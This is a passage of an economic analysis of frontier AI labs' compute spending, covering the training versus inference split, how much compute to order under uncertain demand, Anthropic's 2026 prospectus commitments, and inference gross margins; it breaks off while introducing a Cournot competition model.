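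Later that month, Dylan Patel told him that labs would give less and less of their compute to inference, and that they had been doing so for about three months. He acknowledged that most people expect the opposite. The two accounts could both be right, since Patel's covers a few recent months, mostly at Anthropic, and the other covers two years at OpenAI.

Dylan Patel said that Anthropic was adding more compute every month, while its run-rate revenue was growing by less than it had earlier in the year. He inferred that more of each new megawatt was going to research, and called this "self-evident".

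Anthropic's third-quarter results fit Amodei's account. Sacra puts the ratio of revenue to compute spending at 1.72, down from 2.08. If the gross margin stayed at 80%, training's share of compute spending must have risen from about 58% to 66%. But if the margin fell to 76%, the ratio would be the same with no change in training's share. Such a fall is quite possible because Anthropic had begun renting compute from SpaceX, which Dylan Patel said was charging well above the usual price.

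Even if the share did rise, Anthropic may not have chosen the increase. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and mentions claims that demand is usually weak at that time of year. When customers buy less than a lab expected, the lab can use the spare chips for research. Amodei told Patel that demand determines the split this way, and that research gets less compute when sales are unexpectedly strong.

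Anthropic's behaviour when it was short of compute suggests that it has more control than that. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic had capped customers' use at peak hours, while OpenAI said it would double its limits. Anthropic was also scheduling training around those hours, according to a source familiar with the matter. But Rao said the company would not let compute for model development fall below a minimum, even if this made it harder to serve customers.

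A lab that deliberately uses a larger share of its compute for training has to justify the choice to investors, and Dwarkesh Patel asked how that would go once the labs are public companies. In his example, a lab has 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and can earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt it uses for customers. Raising the training share from 60% to 70% would mean giving up $200 billion a year in revenue. Dylan Patel thought the executives and boards of Anthropic and OpenAI would do it anyway, because building AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, would be far more profitable than selling today's models.

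Capability grows with the logarithm of training compute, so this bet needs a large payoff. Raising training's share of compute from 60% to 70% multiplies training compute by 1.17, which yields 14% of the capability gain from a tripling, or less than two months of growth at the current rate. The lab comes out ahead only if tripling its training compute is worth about $1.4 trillion. Rising revenue per megawatt makes serving customers more attractive, so a lab should respond by training more only if the value of a capability gain is rising even faster.

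AI-assisted research is the most plausible reason a lab might be right to keep compute for itself instead of selling it to customers. If a better model speeds up work on its successor, the lab gets more from each improvement than its customers will pay for. Dylan Patel said OpenAI was reserving some capacity to run a very fast version of its model internally, because the model was worth more to its own researchers than to outside buyers. Rao said that internal use of Claude speeds up model development and helps Anthropic find ways to get more out of each dollar of compute. Neither gave a figure for the speed-up, so it is hard to say whether it would justify turning down $200 billion.

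High margins would let labs devote a somewhat larger share of their compute to training and still cover their compute bills. At a gross margin of 80%, a lab that pays $100 billion for compute and uses 60% of it for training has $100 billion left for other expenses. Raising the training share to 70% would reduce that to $50 billion, and raising it to 80% would leave nothing for salaries or other expenses.

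## Buying compute before demand is known

Building a data centre, or reserving space in one, takes a year or two, so a lab has to decide how much compute to buy long before it knows how much demand there will be. When the capacity arrives, its cost is already fixed, and the lab uses what it needs to serve customers and trains models with the rest. Amodei therefore told Patel that "profitability happens when you underestimated the amount of demand", and that a loss means you overestimated it.

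Take a lab that has signed for $100 billion of compute and expects revenue of $150 billion. At a gross margin of two thirds, serving customers uses compute worth a third of what they pay. If revenue is R, in billions of dollars, then:

- training gets 100 − R/3
- profit is R − 100

| Revenue ($bn) | Compute for customers | Left for training | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 70 | −10 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
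| 150 (the plan) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 210 | 70 | 30 | 110 |
| 300 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

Every extra dollar of sales adds a dollar of profit and takes 33 cents' worth of compute away from training. At $300 billion in sales, customers use all the compute, and the lab has to turn away further business.

The table does not quite support Amodei's statement that the lab would be unprofitable if customers used less than the planned $50 billion of compute. A lab that expected $150 billion in revenue and got $120 billion would still make a $20 billion profit. It would lose money only if revenue fell below $100 billion, a third less than planned. Amodei's statement that a lab that predicted demand exactly would be profitable every year fits the table better.

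How far demand can fall short before the lab loses money depends on its margin. With a margin of m and a planned training share of t, revenue can miss the plan by a fraction (m − t)/(1 − t). This is a third in Amodei's case. It would be a tenth with a margin of 55% and the same training share, and half with a margin of 80% and a training share of 60%. Amodei made a similar point in December 2025 at the DealBook Summit, a *New York Times* conference. Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that he called the range of possible revenues a "cone of uncertainty" and said his margins determined how much buffer he had inside it. Staff and offices reduce that buffer. If they cost a fixed $30 billion in Amodei's case, the lab would need $130 billion to break even, and a 13% shortfall would wipe out the profit.

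When profits are high, the lab has less compute for training. At $210 billion of revenue, it has $30 billion for training instead of $50 billion. If returns to compute are logarithmic and compute normally triples each year, this puts its next model five or six months behind schedule. A lab can limit the delay by setting a minimum for model development, as Anthropic does. If the minimum were $40 billion, the lab would serve $180 billion of demand and turn away the other $30 billion.

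### The trillion-dollar order

Amodei used the same timing to explain why Anthropic was not buying far more compute. Its run-rate revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to roughly $10 billion, and he said it rose by another few billion in January 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic would have to order the compute for late 2027 almost immediately. Amodei imagined a five-year contract for $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion in total. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. He said it would also go bankrupt if growth were fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if his forecast were off by a year.

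Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta as much as $135 billion, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026). Together, these plans total about half of Amodei's imaginary order.

The example sets the compute bill equal to forecast revenue, so the lab would just break even if the forecast came true, and any shortfall would mean a loss. In his one-year model, by contrast, $100 billion of compute goes with $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a lab expecting $1 trillion of revenue would order $667 billion of compute.

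| Revenue at the end of 2027 ($bn a year) | Profit with $1,000bn of compute | Profit with $667bn of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tenfold growth) | 0 | 333 |
| 800 | −200 | 133 |
| 250 (fivefold growth) | −750 | −417 |
| 100 (tenfold growth, a year late) | −900 | −567 |

With the smaller order, $800 billion of revenue produces a healthy profit. The other two cases still look fatal, because a modest error in the growth rate compounds over two years into a fourfold error in revenue.

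These are yearly rates on the day the contract starts, and further growth would shrink the losses. If revenue is a year late but keeps growing tenfold, a lab with the $1 trillion order would take in about $390 billion in 2028 and lose about $610 billion before revenue caught up with the bill. With fivefold growth, revenue would catch up after ten months, and the lab would lose about $400 billion. With the $667 billion order, these losses would fall to about $300 billion and $150 billion respectively. Even the smallest loss is five times what Anthropic raised in its February round, so Amodei's conclusion still holds with the changed ratio.

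The $800 billion case depends on growth almost stopping. If revenue were still growing tenfold a year, it would pass $1 trillion in about five weeks, after the lab had lost only about $10 billion. If revenue stayed at $800 billion, the lab would lose $200 billion a year for five years. A lab can borrow to get through a delay if lenders believe growth will resume, but they may not be able to tell at the time whether it will.

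### How much a lab should order

The newsvendor model is a standard rule in operations research for ordering stock when demand is uncertain. A newspaper seller orders papers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. The seller misses out on the profit from a sale for each paper they are short, and loses the purchase price of each paper left over. The seller should order enough that the chance of meeting all demand equals the profit per paper divided by the sum of that profit and the purchase price.

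With a gross margin of two thirds, $1 of compute brings in $3 from customers. Being $1 of compute short therefore costs the lab $2 of profit, while having $1 too much costs it $1. The lab should buy enough to meet demand in 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, of cases, which is more than the median forecast calls for. This fraction always equals the gross margin, so a lab with a margin of 80% should buy enough to meet demand in four cases out of five. If spare compute is useful for research, the lab should buy still more.

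Amodei's rule sounds far more cautious. According to The Decoder, he said at the DealBook Summit that Anthropic wanted to buy an amount of compute it could pay for even in the "10th percentile" scenario, in which revenue is lower than in nine tenths of the outcomes it considers possible. This rule concerns whether Anthropic can pay for its compute, while the newsvendor model concerns whether it has enough to sell, so the two can be compatible when margins are high.

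Suppose a lab's median forecast for revenue is $100 billion, with a one in ten chance of less than $50 billion and a one in ten chance of more than $200 billion. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then under the newsvendor model the lab should buy enough compute to serve about $126 billion of demand. That costs $42 billion, which the lab could pay even if revenue were only $50 billion. But if it spends another $42 billion on compute for training, its bill is $84 billion, and revenue of $50 billion would leave it $34 billion short.

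It could cover that gap for a year from its reserves, but if the contract runs for five years and revenue never recovers, the gap grows to $170 billion. A newspaper seller who orders too many papers loses one day's money and orders fewer the next morning. A lab that buys too little compute can also correct its mistake, after waiting a year or two for new capacity, but one that buys too much may have to pay for the whole contract.

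The answer depends heavily on how long shortages and surpluses last. If a shortage lasts one year and a surplus lasts five, each $1 of compute the lab is short costs it $2 of profit, and each $1 of excess costs it $5. The lab should then buy only enough compute to meet demand in two cases out of seven. If the shortage lasts two years, it should buy enough to meet demand in four cases out of nine. Both amounts are below median demand. These calculations assume that demand never grows enough to use the surplus and that the lab earns nothing from spare compute. Neither assumption seems likely to hold at the growth rates of early 2026.

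The risk of bankruptcy is another reason to buy less compute, because a bankrupt lab loses all its future profits as well as the money it spent on unused compute. Suppose a larger order would raise expected profit by $20 billion but add five percentage points to the chance of bankruptcy. The order would be a mistake if the lab were worth more than $400 billion, because five percent of that is $20 billion. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion, close to that threshold, shortly before the interview.

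In a February 2026 commentary on the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that overbuying compute ruins a lab only if it can't resell the compute for at least what it is paying. That is a good answer during a shortage, but the lab would most need to sell if overall demand for AI had fallen short of expectations, and its rivals would then have spare capacity too.

### Patel's two objections

Patel thought this caution about buying compute was inconsistent with Amodei's forecasts. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses. If JPMorgan or Moderna did not want to hire them, he argued, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on improving AI.

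Amodei replied that he was fairly sure when the technology would arrive but much less sure when the money would follow. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue could take one or two years to appear, or possibly five, although he was sceptical it would take that long. AI might invent a cure for a disease, but someone would still have to manufacture the drug and get it through regulators. Even after Covid vaccines existed, it took a year and a half to get them to everyone. He saw a milder version of this delay with Claude Code, which a developer can set up easily but a large company must first put through legal and security checks. Large companies were adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but they were still many months behind start-ups.

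This is a good answer about selling to customers, but it is weaker against the suggestion that a lab could put the geniuses to work on its own research, which would not have to wait for customers' procurement. When Patel raised that, Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also noted that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027, whatever contracts a lab was willing to sign.

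Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about the slow spread of AI through the economy but thought his views were inconsistent. He thought that Amodei's predictions about the effects of AI had never matched his predictions about its abilities, and that Amodei sounded more confident than Anthropic's compute purchases implied. Mowshowitz also doubted that Anthropic was free to choose how much compute to buy. Even if it had wanted to risk everything on rapid growth, suppliers might have lacked the compute or refused it credit, and its investors might have objected. The size of its orders is therefore poor evidence of what Amodei believes.

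Patel's other objection was that if profit comes from underestimating demand, Amodei might be predicting profit because Anthropic was systematically underinvesting in compute. Amodei said it wasn't, and that demand was hard to predict. But an unbiased forecaster would guess too high about as often as too low. If a company buys only as much compute as it could pay for in a bad year, demand will exceed its plans in most years, and on Amodei's own account it will then make a profit.

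Patel was right about the pattern, but it need not reflect a mistake. Mowshowitz said roughly that Anthropic would make a profit without meaning to and would seem in hindsight to have bought too little compute, but that its decision could still have been right given what it knew at the time.

Mowshowitz also suggested that a lab could double its order, use three quarters of it for training, and raise money from investors to cover the planned loss. In Amodei's example, the lab would buy $200 billion of compute and still use $50 billion of it to earn $150 billion. The extra $100 billion would triple its compute for training, which is a year's growth at the industry's usual pace, but would turn a $50 billion profit into a $50 billion loss. He accepted that returns to training diminish, but did not think this would matter much to someone who believed Anthropic's projections. He also noted that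 investors have backed labs with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence.

Amodei complained that some of his rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking. At the DealBook Summit he had said that some were "YOLOing" (from "you only live once"). Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) dates those remarks to 3 December. His interviewer there, Andrew Ross Sorkin, had been asking about OpenAI, but Amodei would not say whom he meant. He gave the example of a company that needs to earn $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

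OpenAI had certainly made projections, and the large loss it forecast for 2028 is much like the plan Mowshowitz described. Amodei offered no evidence that his rivals had not done the calculations. They may have done them and concluded that investors would keep funding their losses.

### Demand in 2026

Amodei's forecasts were far too low. In December he did not know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. In February he guessed growth would slow somewhat during the year, and said Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth but not for another tenfold increase.

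By May, Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $30 billion. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate*, Amodei told a developer conference that the company had prepared for revenue to grow tenfold in a year but had seen 80-fold growth. The 80-fold figure was an annualised rate, equivalent to roughly tripling each quarter, so the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, overstates it. Tenfold annual growth would have taken the run-rate from $10 billion to about $18 billion by the end of March. Amodei's statement that Anthropic planned for tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with what he had told Patel three months earlier, but demand exceeded both versions of the plan.

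Anthropic dealt with the shortage by renting all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, had built. This gave it 300 megawatts within a month. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed the terms in a share prospectus that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and a second site, and either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

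A lab that orders too little compute can rent more at short notice, but at a higher price. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's revised prospectus as saying that the company took delivery of $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, and that it cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The option to rent still makes it safer to order too little. If short-notice compute costs twice the usual price, being $1 short costs the lab an extra $1 instead of $2 in lost profit. In the newsvendor model, the lab should then order enough to meet demand in half of all cases, down from two thirds. A lab can rent this way only while somebody has a spare data centre, and Anthropic was lucky that a rival had one.

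### What Anthropic has signed

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all of them for compute and the infrastructure around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). This is close to the trillion dollars in Amodei's example, although his figure was for a single year. Anthropic expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that do not fix an amount. A further amendment on 10 November raised the $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, with commitments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

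| Period | Commitments ($bn) | Average per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 71 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 381 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449 | 30 |

About $214 billion of the $895 billion is in contracts that Anthropic or a supplier can already terminate, or that will begin only if certain conditions are met, such as the supplier finding financing. The remaining $682 billion or so is in contracts without these terms, though not all of it requires payment for unused capacity. Tully found that $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion in seven large contracts in the October filing was non-cancellable. The minimum payments to three cloud companies, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity, total $276 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) assigns $121 billion of this to Google, $110 billion to Amazon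 and $45 billion to Microsoft.

Anthropic also postpones part of the decision through an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips for data centres dedicated to its own use. It reserves the sites early but doesn't commit to chips until its needs "are more certain". According to Tully, chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic can delay committing most of the money. However, Global Data Center Hub (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases.

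A rough calculation shows how these commitments compare with Amodei's rule about bad scenarios. Suppose revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year. Through the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion and owe about $452 billion, a gap of $163 billion. Its other costs that quarter were about $5.7 billion by Cape Fear Advisors' figures, including some pay in shares but excluding a $2 billion charge for matching donations. At that rate, they would add about $96 billion, widening the gap to $259 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, according to Mowshowitz, and raised about $81 billion more when it went public in November. That would cover all but about $47 billion of the gap, which Anthropic would have to make up by dropping some of the conditional contracts, cutting costs or raising more money.

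Four years without growth seems a fair definition of a bad scenario for a business that grew more than elevenfold in the previous year. By that definition, Anthropic's commitments look somewhat larger than Amodei's rule would allow. A slump would be much harder to survive, because if revenue fell by half and stayed there, the gap would be over $300 billion before Anthropic paid any staff.

Anthropic's revenue could fall because its customers have committed to so little future spending. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, around 1% of what it has since promised its suppliers. It has been offering large customers discounts for signing multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which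 would pass some of the forecasting risk on to them. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It also says that it expects its growth rate to decline, and that the spending may not lead to more revenue.

Anthropic could still end up with too little compute. It warns in its prospectus that some suppliers depend on outside financing and may deliver late or not at all. The analyst Nick Patience reports that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline for leasing a site. He also reports that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another supplier, Nscale, depends on money Nscale has not yet raised. Capacity was already tight. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their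 work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT.

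## What is earned on running the models

Amodei's arithmetic depends on a high gross margin on inference. He assumed 75% for a single model and two thirds for a lab's whole year. OpenAI's margin was reportedly about one third in 2025. At that margin, the lab in his one-year example would earn $75 billion in revenue from the $50 billion of compute it uses for customers. It would lose $25 billion instead of making $50 billion.

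### From rent to margin

Labs sell tokens, which are pieces of text three or four characters long. Developers pay more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 4.8, as the PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026) reports in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*.

Four numbers determine the margin:

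- r, the rent for one chip for an hour
- q, the number of tokens, in millions, that the chip can serve in an hour at full load
- u, the fraction of that capacity that customers pay for
- p, the average price of a million tokens

The chip earns pqu an hour and costs r, so the gross margin is

m = 1 − r/(pqu)

Firms usually quote rent per megawatt, because the supply of electricity limits how many chips a data centre can run. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's August interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel put the usual rent at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. The number of chips per megawatt can be estimated from a deal that Dwarkesh Patel describes in *why compute might get 10x more expensive*. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, and he put the price of that deal at $40 million per megawatt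 a year, which implies about 400 chips per megawatt. A rent of $14 million per megawatt is then $35,000 a year for each chip, or $4 an hour.

Suppose the chip can generate 800,000 tokens an hour at full load and the lab sells 70% of them, or 560,000. These tokens cost about $7 per million to produce and bring in $14 per million at Opus prices. The gross margin is 71%. Over a year, a megawatt costs $14 million and brings in $49 million.

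| Change | Revenue per chip-hour | Rent per chip-hour | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14.00 | $4 | 71% |
| Price falls by a fifth, to $20 | $11.20 | $4 | 64% |
| Lab sells 50% of capacity | $10.00 | $4 | 60% |
| Chip serves twice as many tokens | $28.00 | $4 | 86% |
| Rent doubles | $14.00 | $8 | 43% |

The 800,000 tokens and the 70% are invented, but they fit Rolfes's estimate that serving a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens.

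The example leaves out the tokens a model reads, which can account for half the bill. In Rolfes's typical task, an AI agent reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000, and the customer pays 30 cents for the reading and 30 cents for the writing. Reading costs the lab much less, because the chip can process a whole prompt in one pass but needs a separate pass for every token it writes. If reading cost the lab nothing, the margin on that task would be 86%, so the true margin at list prices is probably between 71% and 86%. Anthropic's discounts for text a model has already read and for work that can wait reduce that margin.

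A chip's memory largely determines how many tokens it can serve. Writing one token requires fetching the entire model from memory, so labs process many customers' requests together and use each fetch for all of them. Long conversations also take up memory, which leaves room for fewer requests. Larger models cost more to run, but Rolfes applies the same $7 cost to every model. This gives Anthropic a margin of 86% on Mythos 5, priced at $50, and OpenAI a margin of −17% on GPT-5.6 Luna, priced at $6. Both figures are probably too extreme, since a lab would normally charge less for a model that is cheaper to serve.

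### The margins so far

Anthropic had a gross margin of −94% in 2024, according to The Information, so it spent $1.94 to earn each dollar of revenue. In December 2025 it expected a margin of 40% for the year, ten percentage points below its earlier goal. OpenAI had forecast a margin of 46% for 2025, but its margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% because its server costs grew faster than its revenue. Both companies' margins were well below the two thirds in Amodei's account.

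The estimates for 2026 are much higher, although early in the year Dylan Patel's forecast of Anthropic's compute needs still implied a margin of only one third. His August figure of up to $50 million of revenue per megawatt, with rent at $10 million to $15 million, implies a margin of 70% to 80%.

His revenue figure varied, however. Later in the conversation he said labs earn $30 million to $40 million per megawatt "today", which gives a margin of 50% to 75%. He also imagined Elon Musk telling Anthropic that it was making more than $60 million. The $50 million is best read as a high figure, and it refers only to the megawatts that serve customers. If those are 40% of the total, as he estimated, Anthropic earns $20 million for each megawatt it rents.

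Other estimates for mid-2026 are both higher and lower than his. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's firm, as saying that Anthropic's inference margin rose from about 38% to 70% in a year. Dwarkesh Patel put the margin at probably above 80%, but for Fable alone. The Information published Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* in October, the week Anthropic filed its prospectus. PitchBook's figures were lower. It calculated in June that the gross margin was 29% in the first quarter and was heading for 44% in the second.

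| Period | Gross margin | Source | Costs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −94% | The Information | Company's reported margin |
| 2025 | 40% | The Information | Company's forecast in December |
| First quarter 2026 | 29% | PitchBook | All compute |
| Second quarter 2026 | 44% | PitchBook | All compute, as projected |
| July 2026 | About 70% | Rolfes | Serving Opus at list price |
| August 2026 | 70–80% | Dylan Patel | Usual rent, at peak revenue |
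| Summer 2026 | Above 80% | Dwarkesh Patel | Serving Fable |

### Why the estimates disagree

Training accounts for most of the gap between 44% and 80%. PitchBook took the 71 cents Anthropic spent on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and treated the remaining 29 cents as gross profit. Anthropic's prospectus has since given almost the same figure, 72 cents, for all its compute and infrastructure. PitchBook's calculation therefore subtracts the cost of training future models from the revenue earned on current ones.

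The other differences are smaller but still add up. The table below divides the 56 cents per dollar that PitchBook expected Anthropic to spend on compute in the second quarter, using an invented split that assigns about 60% to training and research. The commission is the 8% of revenue that Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

| Cost per $100 of revenue | Amount | Margin once included |
|---|---|---|
| Chips while they serve paying customers | $14 | 86% |
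| Spare capacity for busy hours | $4 | 82% |
| Free users | $4 | 78% |
| Training, experiments and staff use | $34 | 44% |
| Cloud partners' commissions | $8 | 36% |

There is a case for stopping at almost any row. A lab with spare chips would use the first to decide whether to accept another customer. Amodei's one-year model needs roughly the third, because it counts training separately. Free users cost OpenAI more than Anthropic because OpenAI has far more of them, so leaving them out would overstate OpenAI's margin more than Anthropic's.

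A lab's margin depends on how it accounts for resellers' commissions. PitchBook notes that Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud resellers as revenue, including the part the reseller keeps. Before any training costs, the lab in the table spends $22 on compute for every $100 of sales. Its margin is 78% if it treats the $8 commission as a selling expense, 70% if it treats the commission as a cost of serving customers, and 76% if it leaves the commission out of revenue. Revenue per megawatt would be too high if an analyst included revenue from customers who use Claude on Amazon's chips but left out the chips. Dylan Patel counts those chips as Anthropic's compute.

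Estimates can also differ because they cover different customers. In June, Rolfes, who wrote PitchBook's report, suggested that the margin might be only 15% to 25% on high-volume developers and over 60% on light subscribers. Six weeks later he estimated a margin of about 70% for Opus at list price. Discounts might explain the lower June figure for large developers, but more likely he fitted the June figures to an average that included training costs.

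### What the prospectus leaves open

Anthropic reports one expense for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that this expense includes the cost of training new models, and Sacra warns that dividing revenue by it does not establish a gross margin. Lorica calculates that Anthropic brought in about 40 cents of revenue for each dollar of compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That is a large improvement however the expense is split between training and running models, though part of it could have come from training costs growing more slowly than sales.

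Turning this ratio into a gross margin on inference also requires the training share, t. Solved for the margin, the earlier formula is m = 1 − (1 − t)/ρ, where ρ is revenue divided by the whole compute bill. The results for 2026 are:

| Quarter | ρ | t = 0 | t = 40% | t = 60% | t = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.40 | 28% | 57% | 71% | 86% |
| Second | 2.08 | 52% | 71% | 81% | 90% |
| Third | 1.72 | 42% | 65% | 77% | 88% |

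The column for a training share of zero shows the margin if every chip served customers, which is the lowest it could be. PitchBook estimated this quantity, which came to 52% in the second quarter instead of the projected 44%. Anthropic was certainly training models too, so its true margin on inference must have been higher. If that margin was 85%, training took 69% of the quarter's compute bill.

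Without the training share, nobody outside the company can calculate the margin on inference or the profit on a particular model, or tell whether a better quarter came from cheaper serving or less research. Analysts usually use Dylan Patel's estimate of a 60% training share, which gives an inference margin of 81% for the second quarter. This doesn't independently confirm his margin estimate of 70% to 80%, since his firm presumably estimates the margin and the training share from much of the same evidence.

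Customers who pay by usage provided 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and subscribers provided the rest. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so the margin on subscriptions depends on how much of their allowance they use.

Many of these estimates come from firms that sell research to investors, such as PitchBook and Sacra. SemiAnalysis sells a financial model of the labs that, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), helps investors and companies understand the industry. Wing VC, another source, is a venture capital firm. Such firms gain from being right, but also from making striking claims, and they rarely publish enough of their method for others to check it.

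Their record on Anthropic is fairly good so far. Anthropic's reported third-quarter operating loss of $567 million seems to contradict the forecast in the title of Brookhart and colleagues' July report, but that loss includes a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Without the charge, the company would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. PitchBook's 44% was too low, though it relied on Anthropic's own projection.

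### What is moving the margin in late 2026

The cost of serving a token keeps falling, by a factor of two to three with each generation according to Rolfes. Dylan Patel said the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the generation before. If the rent per megawatt stayed the same, a threefold gain would cut the cost of a token by two thirds and raise a 71% margin to 90%. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, he argues that labs gain most by designing the model, the software and the chip together, because several twofold improvements multiply.

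Labs keep these savings only if prices fall more slowly than costs. According to Wing VC, the price of GPT-3-quality text fell from $60 to 6 cents per million tokens in three years. The price of the best models also fell, from $30 to $1.25, but then rose to about $5 with GPT-5.5. A lab can therefore protect its margin by continually replacing its models with newer ones. Anthropic seems to do this, since more than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*).

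Scarce compute helps a lab that has already signed long contracts, because its rent is fixed, its chips stay busy, and its rivals struggle to find the capacity to undercut it, but it hurts a lab that needs more chips immediately. Dwarkesh Patel found that the price of renting chips at short notice had risen at least 40% from its low in February, and that Google was paying SpaceX about twice that price. Dylan Patel put SpaceX's rents at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. If each megawatt brings in $50 million of revenue, the margin on those chips is only 20% to 50%. Anthropic would still want them, but its average margin falls as they become a larger part of its fleet.

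If training took 60% of compute in both quarters, Anthropic's margin on inference fell from about 81% in the second quarter to 77% in the third. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which explains less than one percentage point of the fall. It blamed most of the decline in its operating margin on the $5 billion of short-term compute. A premium of about 40% over its usual rent for that compute would explain the rest of the fall in its inference margin. If the premium was nearer 100%, as SpaceX's prices suggest, the inference margin would have risen to about 83% had Anthropic paid its usual rent and not cut prices.

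Price cuts may matter more from now on. Sacra lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, a fifth less than Opus 4.8 in July. At Rolfes's serving cost of $7, the cut would lower the margin on written tokens from 72% to 65%. If the new model costs half as much to serve, the margin would rise to about 83%. Fable 5.1 still costs $10 and $50, the same as Mythos 5 did in July, so Anthropic has kept the price of its top models up. Whether it can keep doing so depends on its rivals.

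Customers can also cut their bills, for instance by sending easy work to a cheaper model. Moving a task from Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 halves the price per token, which lowers Anthropic's margin unless Sonnet also costs half as much to run. The annual figures show little sign of customers holding back. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But that measure covers a whole year, so it would be slow to show a change in habits. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

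Kahn notes that Anthropic's fixed cloud commitments would put its margins under heavy pressure if customers held back. How far the gross margin on inference would fall depends on what Anthropic does with the spare chips. In the earlier example, selling 50% of capacity instead of 70% lowers that margin from 71% to 60% if the spare chips stand idle. If the lab uses them for training, the margin stays at 71%, but the company's profit falls by as much as if they were idle.

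A much higher margin would have to come largely from better models. Dwarkesh Patel considered a case in which Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year while its compute only tripled. Each unit of compute would then have to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue. If the rent on compute and the share used for training stayed the same, a margin of 80% would rise to 94% within a year. He called this "quite crazy" and thought it more likely that compute would become much more expensive, in which case the owners of chips and data centres would collect part of what customers pay for better models.

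## Why competition might leave a profit

High margins usually attract rivals, who cut prices until the margins are gone. Amodei expects this to happen only partly in AI. He asked Patel to imagine a textbook example in which a few firms sell somewhat different models. Each firm has a limited amount to invest and can serve customers at low cost. He said the firms would push up one another's research budgets, but with only three or four of them, prices would stay above cost. He called this the Cournot equilibrium, which is named after the economist who described it in 1838.

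### The margin with a few firms

In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total supplied. Suppose n equal firms together supply Q units at a price p, and each unit costs c to serve. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces the amount customers buy by ε%.

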